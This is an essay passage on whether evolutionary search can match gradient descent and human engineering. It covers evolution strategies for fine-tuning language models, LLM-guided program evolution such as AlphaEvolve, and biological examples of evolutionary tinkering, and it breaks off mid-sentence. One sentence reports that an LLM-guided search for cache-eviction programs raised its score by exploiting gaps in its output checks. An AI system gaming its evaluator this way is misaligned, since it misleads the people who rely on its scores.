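Real networks have far too many parameters for anyone to write out the slopes by hand. Computers find them with a procedure called backpropagation. Each layer of a network mostly computes sums of the form $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$, where the $x_j$ are the layer's inputs and the $w_{ij}$ are its parameters. Evaluating the layer therefore takes about one multiplication per parameter. Backpropagation starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards. By the time it reaches this layer, it has already found the slope of the error for each of the layer's outputs, $\delta_i$. Two calculations remain:

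$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta_i$$

The left one gives the slope for every parameter in the layer, and the right one gives the slopes that the previous layer needs. Each takes one multiplication per parameter, so the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Evaluating a network and finding its exact gradient together take about as much computation as three evaluations, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. The main drawback is memory, because the computer has to store every $x_j$ until the backward pass.

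Without backpropagation, the obvious way to find the gradient is to change one parameter at a time and measure the error after each change, which takes a billion evaluations for a billion parameters. Another way is to change all the parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two errors. The difference gives the slope along that direction, and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the accuracy of this estimate when the error is locally a straight slope. For $d$ parameters and $N$ random directions,

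$$\frac{\text{average squared error of the estimate}}{\text{squared length of the gradient}} = \frac{d+1}{N}$$

With a billion parameters, evolutionary search has to try a billion directions just to reduce the error in its gradient estimate to the size of the gradient itself. The figures in the table are based on an assumed time of a thousandth of a second per evaluation.

| Method, for a billion parameters | Cost in evaluations | Time |
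|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | about 3 | 0.003 seconds |
| One parameter at a time | 1 billion | 12 days |
| Random directions, error as large as the gradient | 2 billion | 23 days |
| Random directions, error a tenth as large | 200 billion | 6 years |

All of this buys a single step, and training takes many thousands of them.

### Selection as noisy gradient descent

The two methods are more closely related than this makes them seem. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that selection among small mutations behaves on average like gradient descent. Their procedure needs no population. It takes one network, adds to every parameter a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, and accepts the mutation with probability

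$$\min\left(1,\, e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}\right)$$

where $\Delta U$ is the change in the error. Mutations that reduce the error always survive. Harmful ones survive occasionally, and less often when $\beta$ is large. If the mutations are small, the average movement of the parameters $x$ over many independent runs follows

$$\frac{d\langle x \rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U$$

Here $\nabla U$ is the gradient, so this is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the average step still points straight down the gradient, but its length is fixed at about $0.4\sigma$. Simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the same correspondence for mutations of ordinary size.

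The theorem holds only on average. In a network with a billion parameters, a typical mutation has a length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about $32{,}000\sigma$, of which only $0.4\sigma$ is useful movement. Under the strict rule, the random part shrinks to the size of the useful part only when averaged over roughly $\pi d$ mutations, about 3 billion. The theorem therefore describes the direction in which selection moves a network but does not change the naive estimate of how much computation this takes. It also covers only the simplest kind of evolutionary algorithm. Schemes that alter a network's structure, or in which members of a population exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

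### Evolution strategies for language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained large language models with billions of parameters using far fewer trials than the naive estimate seems to require. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters so that it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular tasks, such as solving mathematical problems.

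Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using populations of only 30. Earlier researchers had used populations in the thousands for networks of a few million parameters. The method is an evolution strategy, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that dates from the 1960s. Each round has four steps:

1. Make 30 variants of the model by adding random noise $\varepsilon_i$, scaled by a small number $\sigma$, to all its parameters.
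2. Let each variant answer a set of questions, and score the answers.
3. Convert each score to $Z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of the 30.
4. Move the parent model towards the variants that did well and away from those that did badly.

In symbols, with parameters $\theta$, population size $N$ and step size $\alpha$, the last step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

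No variant survives as such. The next parent is a weighted blend of them all.

Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950, as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. They gave all three methods the same number of attempts at questions. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, against 21.4 for the better GRPO setting and 17.9 for PPO. On the smallest model, it raised accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while GRPO reached 0.5 per cent.

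These baselines do not follow an exact gradient of the score, because a Countdown answer is either right or wrong, and such a score has no useful slope to calculate. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then uses gradient descent to make the better answers more likely. So it also relies on trial and error, but it samples random answers instead of random parameters. Backpropagation has its full advantage only when the error itself varies smoothly with the parameters, as it does in pretraining.

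A later test also casts doubt on the size of the gap. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' code against a different implementation of GRPO, on two models and four sets of problems. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Both groups tried the same two models on Countdown, with these accuracies in per cent:

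| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy did about equally well in both studies, but GRPO did more than twice as well in the second as in the first. GRPO probably performed below its best in the original comparison, although differences in how the two groups measured accuracy may also explain part of the gap. Other work suggests that the two methods perform about equally well. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of 72.07 per cent for a plain evolution strategy, 73.26 for GRPO and 73.53 for an evolution strategy that focuses more on difficult questions.

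Parity is remarkable for a method that never calculates a gradient. Skipping the gradient also saves memory, so a computer can hold many more models at once. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, saved more memory by simplifying the noise. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, ordinary noise consists of nearly 17 million random numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, needs only 8,192, because it multiplies a random column by a random row. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that this raises the variance of the estimate by just 0.098 per cent for a table of that size.

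EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel on one graphics processor, compared with 64 for GRPO. Given the same time and hardware, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with EGGROLL reached 35 per cent on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23 per cent. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 12 hours on 32 processors, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 13 to 30 per cent. They could not compare this with GRPO, which needed too much memory. Kaya and Hashemi later changed the method to use one evaluation per random direction instead of two. With the same training time, this change added 7.9 points to a 14-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K.

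### Why thirty trials can be enough

Thirty trials cannot give an accurate gradient in a space of billions of dimensions. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, nearly all the variants scored worse than their parent, round after round, yet the parent kept improving. This refuted what had been the most likely explanation for the improvement, that some variants happened to be good and the parent moved towards them.

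The variants all lie at almost exactly the same distance from the parent, because the lengths of random steps hardly differ in a space of so many dimensions. Moving that far in any direction damages the model by a similar amount. If the parent solves 60 per cent of the puzzles and the variants solve between 50 and 54 per cent, the variants at 54 still show which directions are better, and subtracting the average removes the damage they share. Smaller mutations produced more variants that beat the parent, but they slowed training because irregularities in the scores obscured the tiny differences. Following only the best of the 30 directions also worked less well than blending them all. Variants that do worse than the parent still provide useful information, and a rule that kept only improvements would have stalled.

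Blending a larger population also reduces irrelevant movement. In Dailey and colleagues' analysis, the expected movement in the best direction does not depend on the population size $N$, but the irrelevant movement in all other directions has a length of about $\alpha\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, this comes to about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for every useful unit.

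Whether that matters depends on the shape of the landscape. In simplified form, their formula for the average gain from one step is

$$\text{gain} \approx \alpha c - \frac{\alpha^2 T}{2N}$$

Here $c$ is how steeply the score rises in the best direction, as far as the trials can detect it, and $T$ is the total curvature, the sum of how sharply the score bends downwards in each direction. If the two terms cancel when $N$ is 3, a population of 30 gets 90 per cent of the largest possible gain, and a population of 300 gets 99 per cent. In the Sudoku experiment, the gain levelled off near 30.

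The same formula implies that the naive estimate would be right if the score bent equally in every direction. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the gain is $c^2N/2T$. A step along the exact gradient is limited only by the curvature in its own direction, $\lambda$, so it can gain $c^2/2\lambda$ if the scores are reliable. To match that, the population has to be roughly $T/\lambda$, which depends on how many directions the score bends noticeably in rather than on the number of parameters. If the score bends equally in all of a billion directions, this ratio is a billion, but if it bends noticeably in only a thousand of them, a thousand trials are enough.

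The wandering also partly cancels out. Dailey and colleagues cite a measurement by William Hoy and others, who found that the total movement of a model's parameters matches a random walk to within a few per cent. As with the loaded coin, a slight bias in each round adds up faster than the random scatter. Over 500 rounds, the ratio of irrelevant to useful movement could fall from 15,000 to about 700.

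The irrelevant movement doesn't harm performance on the task being scored, but it can harm performance on others. Abdi and colleagues found that after 500 rounds of training on Countdown, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95 per cent of the parameters practically unchanged, while the evolution strategy changed most of them. With the evolution strategy, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense not used in training, kept falling after its Countdown score had levelled off, and ended about 10 per cent below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO.

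### Trained models and random starts

In all these fine-tuning experiments, the search started from a model that gradient descent had already trained. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had found that fine-tuning works almost as well when it can adjust only a small number of combinations of the parameters. A search over billions of parameters therefore has far fewer effective dimensions.

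Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, showed how much the starting point matters by removing almost all of the search. They made 5,000 random changes to a trained model, kept the 50 versions that scored best, and had those vote on each answer. There were no successive rounds, so improvements could not accumulate. With the same amount of computation for training, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Part of the improvement came from putting answers in the expected format, and having 50 models vote takes 50 times as much computation per question as using one. Still, helpful changes were common near these models, and more common near larger ones.

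Small random changes that help are extremely rare in untrained networks. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola used networks that predict how a curve continues. A thousand small random changes to an untrained network produced nothing useful, but after pretraining on many kinds of curve, some of the changes made the network continue a straight line correctly. This agrees with Dailey and colleagues' observation that many variants beat the parent at the start of fine-tuning but almost none do later, once the easy improvements are gone.

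Training from a random start is a more relevant test of the evolutionary argument. Dailey and colleagues trained a network from a random start to recognize handwritten digits with a population of 16, but the network had only 60,000 parameters and the problem is easy. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model to predict text one character at a time, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The smallest population did far worse than the large ones. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, slightly better than the 3.58 of a comparison model trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step, but it needed about 180 times as many processor-hours.

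Even that factor is hard to interpret, because the two models had different designs and the comparison model was trained with the plainest form of gradient descent, which engineers don't usually use for language models. Nobody has yet pretrained a large language model by mutation and selection, so we can infer little from the fine-tuning results about how much compute that would take.

### An evolved antenna

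A blind search needs only a score for each design, so it can work on designs for which no one can calculate a useful gradient, such as a structure that can gain or lose parts. The best-known success is an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites. Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms, one that evolved branching instructions for building the antenna and one that evolved a list of numbers describing its shape. The best antenna from each outperformed the helical wire antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

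The evolved shapes looked like bent paper clips, and an engineer would have had little reason to draw them. According to a description quoted in Boing Boing's *Evolved antenna designs* (2004), one of the early designs gave a strong signal over a wider range of angles and did not need two extra circuits. When a change in the satellites' planned orbit changed the requirements, the team mostly just rewrote the scoring rule. NASA Tech Briefs reported that within a month they had evolved two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. One of the new designs flew in March 2006 and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

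This shows that engineers can miss good designs that blind search finds. But antenna design is a small problem. The physics is understood well enough for a computer to score a candidate without anyone building it, and people chose what the algorithms could vary and what counted as good. The comparison also used only one contractor's design, and that contractor might have done better with more time.

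### Letting a language model propose the changes

Since 2023, language models have done part of the job Turing gave to an intelligent experimenter, choosing which changes to try. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature*, a language model rewrote short programs and a second program scored the results. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen for AlphaEvolve, which also succeeded on variants of matrix multiplication and some practical problems at Google.

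*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe AlphaEvolve's loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system picks some of the better programs from its database and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
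4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. The best ones go back into the database, which also preserves some variety, and the loop repeats.

Selection works here as it does in any evolutionary algorithm, but the mutations are not blind, because the language model that makes them was trained on a vast amount of human code and is given the program it is changing as input.

In its most famous result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, which Volker Strassen devised in 1969, needs 49. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that the system's evolutionary search found the new method through 15 mutations to a program that itself used gradient descent to search for the numbers in the method.

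To find out how much the language model contributes, researchers can replace its proposals with random ones. AlphaEvolve's published tests did not include this replacement, but results were worse when only small language models made the proposals, according to Graphcore's *AlphaEvolve*. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) reports a test with random proposals in a system that searches for formulas to fit data. The random version swapped a randomly chosen part of a formula for another random part, and its formulas were less accurate on both oscillating systems in the test.

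A language model's proposals do not always beat random mutations. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares three kinds of search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. On a measure of how much information the codes hold, random search scored 299 and the language model 704. A conventional evolutionary algorithm with random mutations scored 1,037, using 14,000 evaluations to the language model's 213,000. But a good code must also withstand many errors, and the algorithm that scored 1,037 had received no feedback about that. On a figure of merit that counts both, the language model's best codes reached 8, or 12 counting a code that splits into smaller ones. A second conventional algorithm, which represented the codes differently, found codes for two sizes at which the language model had failed, but exact checks put their figure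 of merit at 4 or less.

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) followed 150 chains in which a language model changed a program 300 times in a row. In 71 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs, while random mutation produced about 250. Sensible mutations are more likely to help, but a search that keeps returning to the same ones can miss a strange design like the bent antenna.

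If the language model is good enough, the evolutionary part may add little. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a given space, at a total cost of $28. The system kept only its current best program and asked the language model for one revision at a time. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 similar systems for recommending and ranking items, which found that none had been compared with a random search on the same budget. However, *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) did run an equal-budget test, on programs that share out the capacity of a mobile network, with 64 proposals from the same language model for each method. Asking repeatedly without selection gained little after the first few answers, while the versions with selection kept improving.

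*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what a language model can drop from its working memory. It concludes that the method refines designs near its starting point and does not discover very different ones. The search also found two ways to raise its score by exploiting a gap in the checks on its output. Much of the foresight therefore still comes from the people who write the scoring rules. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months adjusting the goals and constraints they gave AlphaEvolve before it produced solutions they could use.

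## The tinkerer and the engineer

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) gave three reasons for objecting to the common comparison between natural selection and an engineer. Unlike natural selection, an engineer plans the product in advance. An engineer also has materials and machines made for the job. Finally, a good engineer's product comes close to the best that the technology of the day allows, whereas organisms have many faults. Jacob quoted Darwin's list of these faults, which includes bees that die from using their sting and fir trees that waste huge amounts of pollen.

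Jacob thought that natural selection had no real counterpart in human behaviour, but he suggested comparing it to a tinkerer, who doesn't know exactly what he is going to make and builds something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard. Evolution made wings from legs and part of the ear from a piece of jaw, much as a tinkerer makes a roulette wheel from a bicycle wheel or a radio cabinet from a broken chair.

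Jacob took the contrast from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, whose book *La Pensée sauvage* (1962) compares mythical thinking to *bricolage*, the French word for odd-job work. In Lévi-Strauss's account, an engineer obtains the tools and raw materials that a project needs. The *bricoleur* has a limited stock, left over from earlier jobs, and has to make do with "whatever is at hand", so each new job starts with looking back through that stock. Lévi-Strauss thought that bricolage could produce brilliant results. He also softened the contrast by noting that engineers too can use only the knowledge and techniques their society already has, a qualification that Jacob left out.

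### Jacob's examples half a century later

Jacob took his account of the lung from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Some freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen, so they swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish with a larger surface there absorbed more, so selection favoured pouches in the oesophagus, which over time evolved into lungs. The example has held up well, and in embryos the lungs still begin as a bud on the front part of the gut.

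The anatomy in Jacob's example of the eye has also held up. Octopus and vertebrate eyes both have a lens and work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in octopuses and away from it in vertebrates. In vertebrates the nerve fibres lie in front of these cells and have to leave through a gap in the retina, which creates a blind spot. Jacob treated the difference as a sign of tinkering, because he thought that tinkerers facing the same problem reach different solutions and engineers do not. His claim about engineers is doubtful, since they have powered cars with steam, petrol, diesel and electricity.

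Jacob was right that most new genes come from altered copies of old ones, but he was wrong to rule out other origins. He put the chance that a working protein would appear from a random string of amino acids at practically zero, and concluded that entirely new DNA sequences could not have been of any importance once complex organisms existed. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak tested about six trillion random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, for the ability to bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about one in 100 billion could do it. Binding a molecule is a modest function, but large populations can produce something that rare. Biologists have also identified genes that arose from non-coding DNA, including the human ones that Wilke cited against Sewell.

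Jacob's last example was the human brain. Following the neurobiologist Paul MacLean, he described an old structure that handles emotions and bodily functions, with the neocortex added on top to handle thought. He compared the result to an old horse cart with a jet engine. In 2020 Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen summarized why specialists had long rejected this layered picture. All vertebrates have the same main divisions of the brain, and reptiles and birds have a counterpart of the cortex. Mammals enlarged and reorganized tissue that was already there. This fits Jacob's general thesis better than his example did, because evolution modified an existing part. But it removes a reason for optimism about AI. If thought ran in a separate part of the brain, people might hope to copy that part and ignore the rest.

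### How the image changed its purpose

Jacob used the tinkerer to explain why organisms are imperfect and why their form depends on history. He concluded that life on another planet, even one like Earth, would almost certainly not look like people, because it would have met different opportunities in a different order. He said only that tinkering takes a long time, not how quickly an engineer could produce the same results, so anyone who uses his image in the evolutionary argument has to support claims about the engineer's speed separately.

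Many biologists at first found Jacob's essay obvious, according to the encyclopedia entry *"Evolution and Tinkering" (1977), by Francois Jacob*. They began to cite it explicitly after 1983, when Walter Gehring's laboratory discovered the homeobox, a stretch of DNA in genes that control the layout of an animal's body. Researchers soon found the homeobox in animals from flies to humans, which meant that evolution had built very different bodies with some of the same genes.

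*Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution* (Morange, 2013) describes how the purpose of the tinkerer image changed. Darwin used it to describe how evolution proceeds. In his book on orchids, he imagined a man who builds a machine for a special purpose from old wheels, springs and pulleys, only slightly altered. Jacob tied the image to imperfection. Others later used it to argue against intelligent design, and synthetic biologists, who build new functions into living cells, used it to promote their projects. Morange doubts that there is a clear line between tinkerers and engineers. He also thinks the limits biologists have ascribed to evolution mostly reflect gaps in their own knowledge. Jacob's claim about new genes is an example.

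Powell and Buchanan used the image to defend genetic enhancement. A critic of enhancement, in a blog post for The New Atlantis, quotes Buchanan as saying that opponents hold a "rosy pre-Darwinian view" of nature. In *Breaking evolution's chains*, he and Powell argue that ordinary evolution works under constraints that deliberate modification could remove.

Ordinary biology has several examples. Selection hardly acts on what happens after an animal has finished reproducing, so it does little to prevent the diseases of old age. Each improvement spreads through the deaths of animals that lack it, and Haldane calculated how many deaths this takes. A useful gene in one kind of animal rarely passes to another. Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of a new snake venom, which doesn't help foxes or lions.

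The book-chapter version of *Breaking evolution's chains* criticizes evolution largely because it has a very limited ability to give people what they rightly value, and because it destroys life and causes suffering on a massive scale. This explains the words "morally blind" in the phrase that LessWrong quoted. A process can be indifferent to human welfare and still be good at producing intelligence, which often helps animals survive and reproduce. In the quoted phrase, only "tightly shackled" bears on AI.

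### Path dependence

Path dependence is the constraint that most clearly separates evolution from an ideal engineer. What evolution can build next depends on what it has already built. Boudry and Pigliucci (2013), in *The mismeasure of machine*, illustrate this with the giraffe's laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the larynx near the top of the neck. The nerve runs down the neck, loops around the aorta near the heart and runs back up, a detour of about 15 feet.

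In the fish-like ancestors of giraffes, the corresponding nerve took a fairly direct route to a gill and passed behind an artery on the way. As later animals evolved necks and the heart moved further from the head, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each slight increase in the nerve's length did very little harm. Moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would save several metres, but the embryo would have to develop differently from an early stage, and no series of small changes would produce that. A surgeon or an engineer would disconnect the nerve and reroute it.

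Path dependence also makes it hard to add several parts at once. Yudkowsky's essay considers a mutation B that raises fitness by 5 per cent, but only in animals that already have another mutation, A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is

$$0.01 \times 5\% = 0.05\%$$

Suppose a new mutation, B, helps only animals that also have gene A. While A is rare, B's chance of spreading to the whole population is about 0.1 per cent by Haldane's rule. Once every animal has A, the chance is about 10 per cent. So the parts of a complicated mechanism tend to evolve one after another, and each usually has to help as soon as it appears. A programmer, by contrast, can write a hundred parts that are useless alone and switch them on together.

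Evolution can still produce mechanisms in which every part needs the others. After B has spread, a new version of A that relies on B can evolve, and then neither works alone. Every stage worked, but someone who looks only at the finished mechanism may conclude that it could not have evolved in stages.

Some designs, though, may have no series of useful stages leading to them. The standard example is the wheel, which Rothschild notes in a review essay is virtually unknown in nature but found throughout human cultures. A wheel has to turn freely on its axle, but the blood vessels and nerves that a living limb needs would twist and tear after a few turns. A joint lets a limb rotate part of the way, and improving a joint does not turn it into a wheel. Other designs may be reachable, but only by a very narrow route. *The computational complexity of progress* describes such a route as a path that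 twists through a fitness landscape with many dimensions, where the share of mutations that stay on the path shrinks exponentially as the genome grows.

But the lack of wheels in animals is weaker evidence of evolution's limits than it seems. Many bacteria have a rotating part, the flagellum, which a molecular motor spins to push the cell along. At that size, the rotating part needs no blood supply. Large animals may lack wheels partly because they would gain little from them. Wheels are of little use without flat, hard ground, and Rothschild suggests that limbs or wind-blown vehicles may be better even for crossing Mars. The giraffe's nerve is a clearer case, because a shorter nerve would do the same job with less tissue and less delay.

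### How engineers work in practice

Jacob's engineer, with a full plan and purpose-made parts, is an ideal, and real inventors reuse a great deal. Hyejin Youn and three colleagues studied US patents back to 1790, treating each of the patent office's technology codes as a word and each invention as a phrase. *Most innovations are rephrasings of past techs* (2015) reports that about 40 per cent of patents refined existing ones, and that most new patents combine existing ideas. Entirely new categories of invention were common during the industrial revolution but became much rarer in the 1870s, according to INET Oxford's *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015). In another analysis of the codes, Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky found a "very limited role" for original technologies.

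These figures may understate how much is new, since officials decide when a technology is different enough to get its own code. Still, Jacob's remark about evolution, "To create is to recombine", also describes most patents. Even a fixed stock of parts leaves plenty of room for new combinations, since a thousand components can form about 166 million different groups of three.

Engineers also find new uses for old devices, much as evolution does. De Lorenzo (2018), in *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology*, compares an example of each. Feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and later helped birds fly, while engineers adapted a system for loading bombs onto aircraft to swap the batteries of electric cars. De Lorenzo thinks cases like this narrow the gap Jacob saw between tinkering and engineering.

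Engineers inherit old decisions too. Railways in the American South had rails 5 feet apart, while most lines in the North used 4 feet 8½ inches, so freight had to change trains at many junctions. No company could gain much by switching alone, because its trains would no longer fit its neighbours' tracks. For decades the railways were in much the same position as a population on a local optimum. Then, over two days in 1886, the railways stopped their trains while workers moved one rail 3 inches inward on more than 11,000 miles of track. Selection could not make a change like this, because the railways had to coordinate it in advance and stop running while it was made.

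In *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025), the psychologist Edward Wasserman argues that human design is largely a matter of variation and selection. He cites a study of the sound holes of 470 violins. Over several centuries, the holes changed from simple circles to long f-shapes, which made the instruments more powerful. The researchers suggested that craftsmen made small accidental errors when they copied older instruments, and that buyers preferred the louder results. Wasserman's other examples include the Post-it note. One 3M employee made a weak adhesive by accident, and another tried it on slips of paper. This took 12 years, during which neither knew what the final product would be.

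The violin study does not rule out foresight. A maker who suspected that longer holes were louder would probably still lengthen them a little at a time, because spoiling an instrument is expensive, and the measurements would look much the same. The second 3M employee, Art Fry, also had a definite problem in mind: he wanted a bookmark that would stay in place without damaging the page. He didn't know what the product would look like, but he could tell whether each attempt made a better bookmark, whereas evolution has no purpose to judge variants by.

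Machine-learning research involves more tinkering than most engineering. The neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin ran on two graphics cards made for video games. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, mainly combined components already used in other networks. Researchers often keep a change because it works, without knowing why. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tried several versions of one component of the transformer and found some that improved results. He offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Developers of several major language models later adopted one of those versions.

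Even this was more directed than mutation. Shazeer tried versions of a component that had already helped in other networks, and compared them in training runs designed for the purpose. Once he published the results, every laboratory could use them. In nature, a comparable improvement would stay in one lineage unless others happened to evolve it too.

### Engineers working on living things

Boudry and Pigliucci ask instead where engineering metaphors fail for organisms. They accept that evolved organs can be excellent, but say that evolution may achieve this in ways no sensible designer would think of. Evolution can never start a design over, so it patches existing structures, and the results contain redundant and overlapping parts. Such a body looks badly organized, but it often survives damage that would stop a machine in which every part is essential.

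An animal can be skilful without containing sophisticated engineering. In experiments, people catch a high ball by following a simple rule, though they seem to be solving a difficult physics problem. They watch the ball and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. Baseball players who have to stand still are poor at predicting where a ball will land. This gives some support to optimists about AI, since copying an evolved ability may take much less than solving the problem that the animal appears to solve.

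Boudry and Pigliucci's third point is less encouraging for engineers. Unlike the blueprint it is often called, a genome does not let an engineer see which part does what, because one gene can affect many traits, one trait can depend on many genes, and some genes partly duplicate the work of others. Biologists who want a particular trait therefore usually cannot work out which changes would produce it. Boudry and Pigliucci predicted that synthetic biologists would mostly either borrow genes with known effects, such as the polar fish antifreeze gene that researchers put into tomatoes, or make random mutations and select the useful ones. They doubted that anyone could soon design an animal like the greyhound from scratch, although breeders had produced it without knowing anything about its genes.

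That prediction still looks sound for whole organisms. The design of single proteins has advanced much further, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on it. Many of the programs that protein designers now use are neural networks trained on the structures of natural proteins, so they draw on what evolution has already produced.

This is part of the track record that premise 3′ of the evolutionary argument needs, and it is mixed. But biologists who modify a cell have to work with what evolution left behind, while AI engineers can choose their own materials and arrange them to suit the task.

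But AI engineers have partly given up the blueprint too. Boudry and Pigliucci point out that neural networks trained for the same task can differ internally because of accidents such as their random starting points, and that researchers often cannot reconstruct how a network works. They are right about the result, though their description of training as trial and error is misleading for gradient descent. Like a dog breeder, someone who trains a network can obtain an ability without knowing which internal changes produced it.

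In 2013, Boudry and Pigliucci thought that the effort to build a truly intelligent, conscious machine had stalled, possibly because researchers had tried to reverse-engineer the brain as if it were an electronic computer. Consciousness aside, AI's abilities have since advanced. But their explanation for the stall has held up better than their judgement of the field's progress, because most of the later gains came from training large networks rather than designing intelligence piece by piece.

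### Differences of kind and of degree

Whether or not organisms are well designed, they can share properties with machines that affect how easily they change (Calcott, 2014). One is modularity, where the difference is a matter of degree. De Lorenzo notes that an engineer's modules usually have clear boundaries and standard connections. Biological parts are soft and tend to interact in unplanned ways. Comparisons of microbial genomes suggest that a cell needs about 300 to 500 functions, but no gene is common to all the genomes, so different microbes meet the same needs with different parts. Even so, de Lorenzo finds considerable modularity in the smallest bacterial genomes.

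Evolution and engineering also differ only in degree in their use of trial and error and their reuse of what already exists. Engineers do both constantly, but they can work faster and remember the results. Borrowing ideas is harder to classify as a difference of degree or of kind. Bacteria often pass genes to distant relatives, somewhat as engineers copy one another, but animals rarely do, so for the evolution of brains the difference was close to one of kind.

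The clearest difference in kind is that every stage of a lineage has to live and reproduce, while an engineer's prototype can lie in pieces on a bench for a year. Engineers have a harder task in one respect, because they usually have to produce a particular thing, whereas evolution can keep anything that happens to help. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* attributes the modest record of evolutionary methods in long-term engineering projects to this sort of mismatch, since those projects lack the conditions that make adaptation work so well in the wild.

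An engineer can take a design apart without having a theory of intelligence. Before 2017, most language-processing systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Within a few years, researchers had replaced nearly all of them with transformers, while keeping much of the same text, hardware and training methods. They did not need to build a series of working hybrids between the two designs. An animal lineage could not switch to another type of nervous system in this way, however large the eventual benefit.

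## How evolved designs compare with engineered ones

We can't infer how good evolution's designs are from how slowly and blindly it works. Researchers have measured how close a few evolved organs and molecules come to physical limits, or how they compare with machines that do a similar job.

### Seeing a single photon

Light comes in indivisible units called photons, so no detector can respond to less than one. Rods, the cells people use to see in dim light, reach this limit. According to *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*, a dark-adapted rod gives a detectable response to one photon, while cones, which people use in daylight, need hundreds.

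A person may still fail to notice what a rod detects. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, put three young men in a dark chamber and asked them, thousands of times, which of two moments had contained a photon. In the 2,420 trials that met the test for a single photon, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time. When they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time. Only about 6 per cent of these trials produced any signal in the retina, by the researchers' estimate. Someone who noticed every such signal and guessed the rest of the time would be right in

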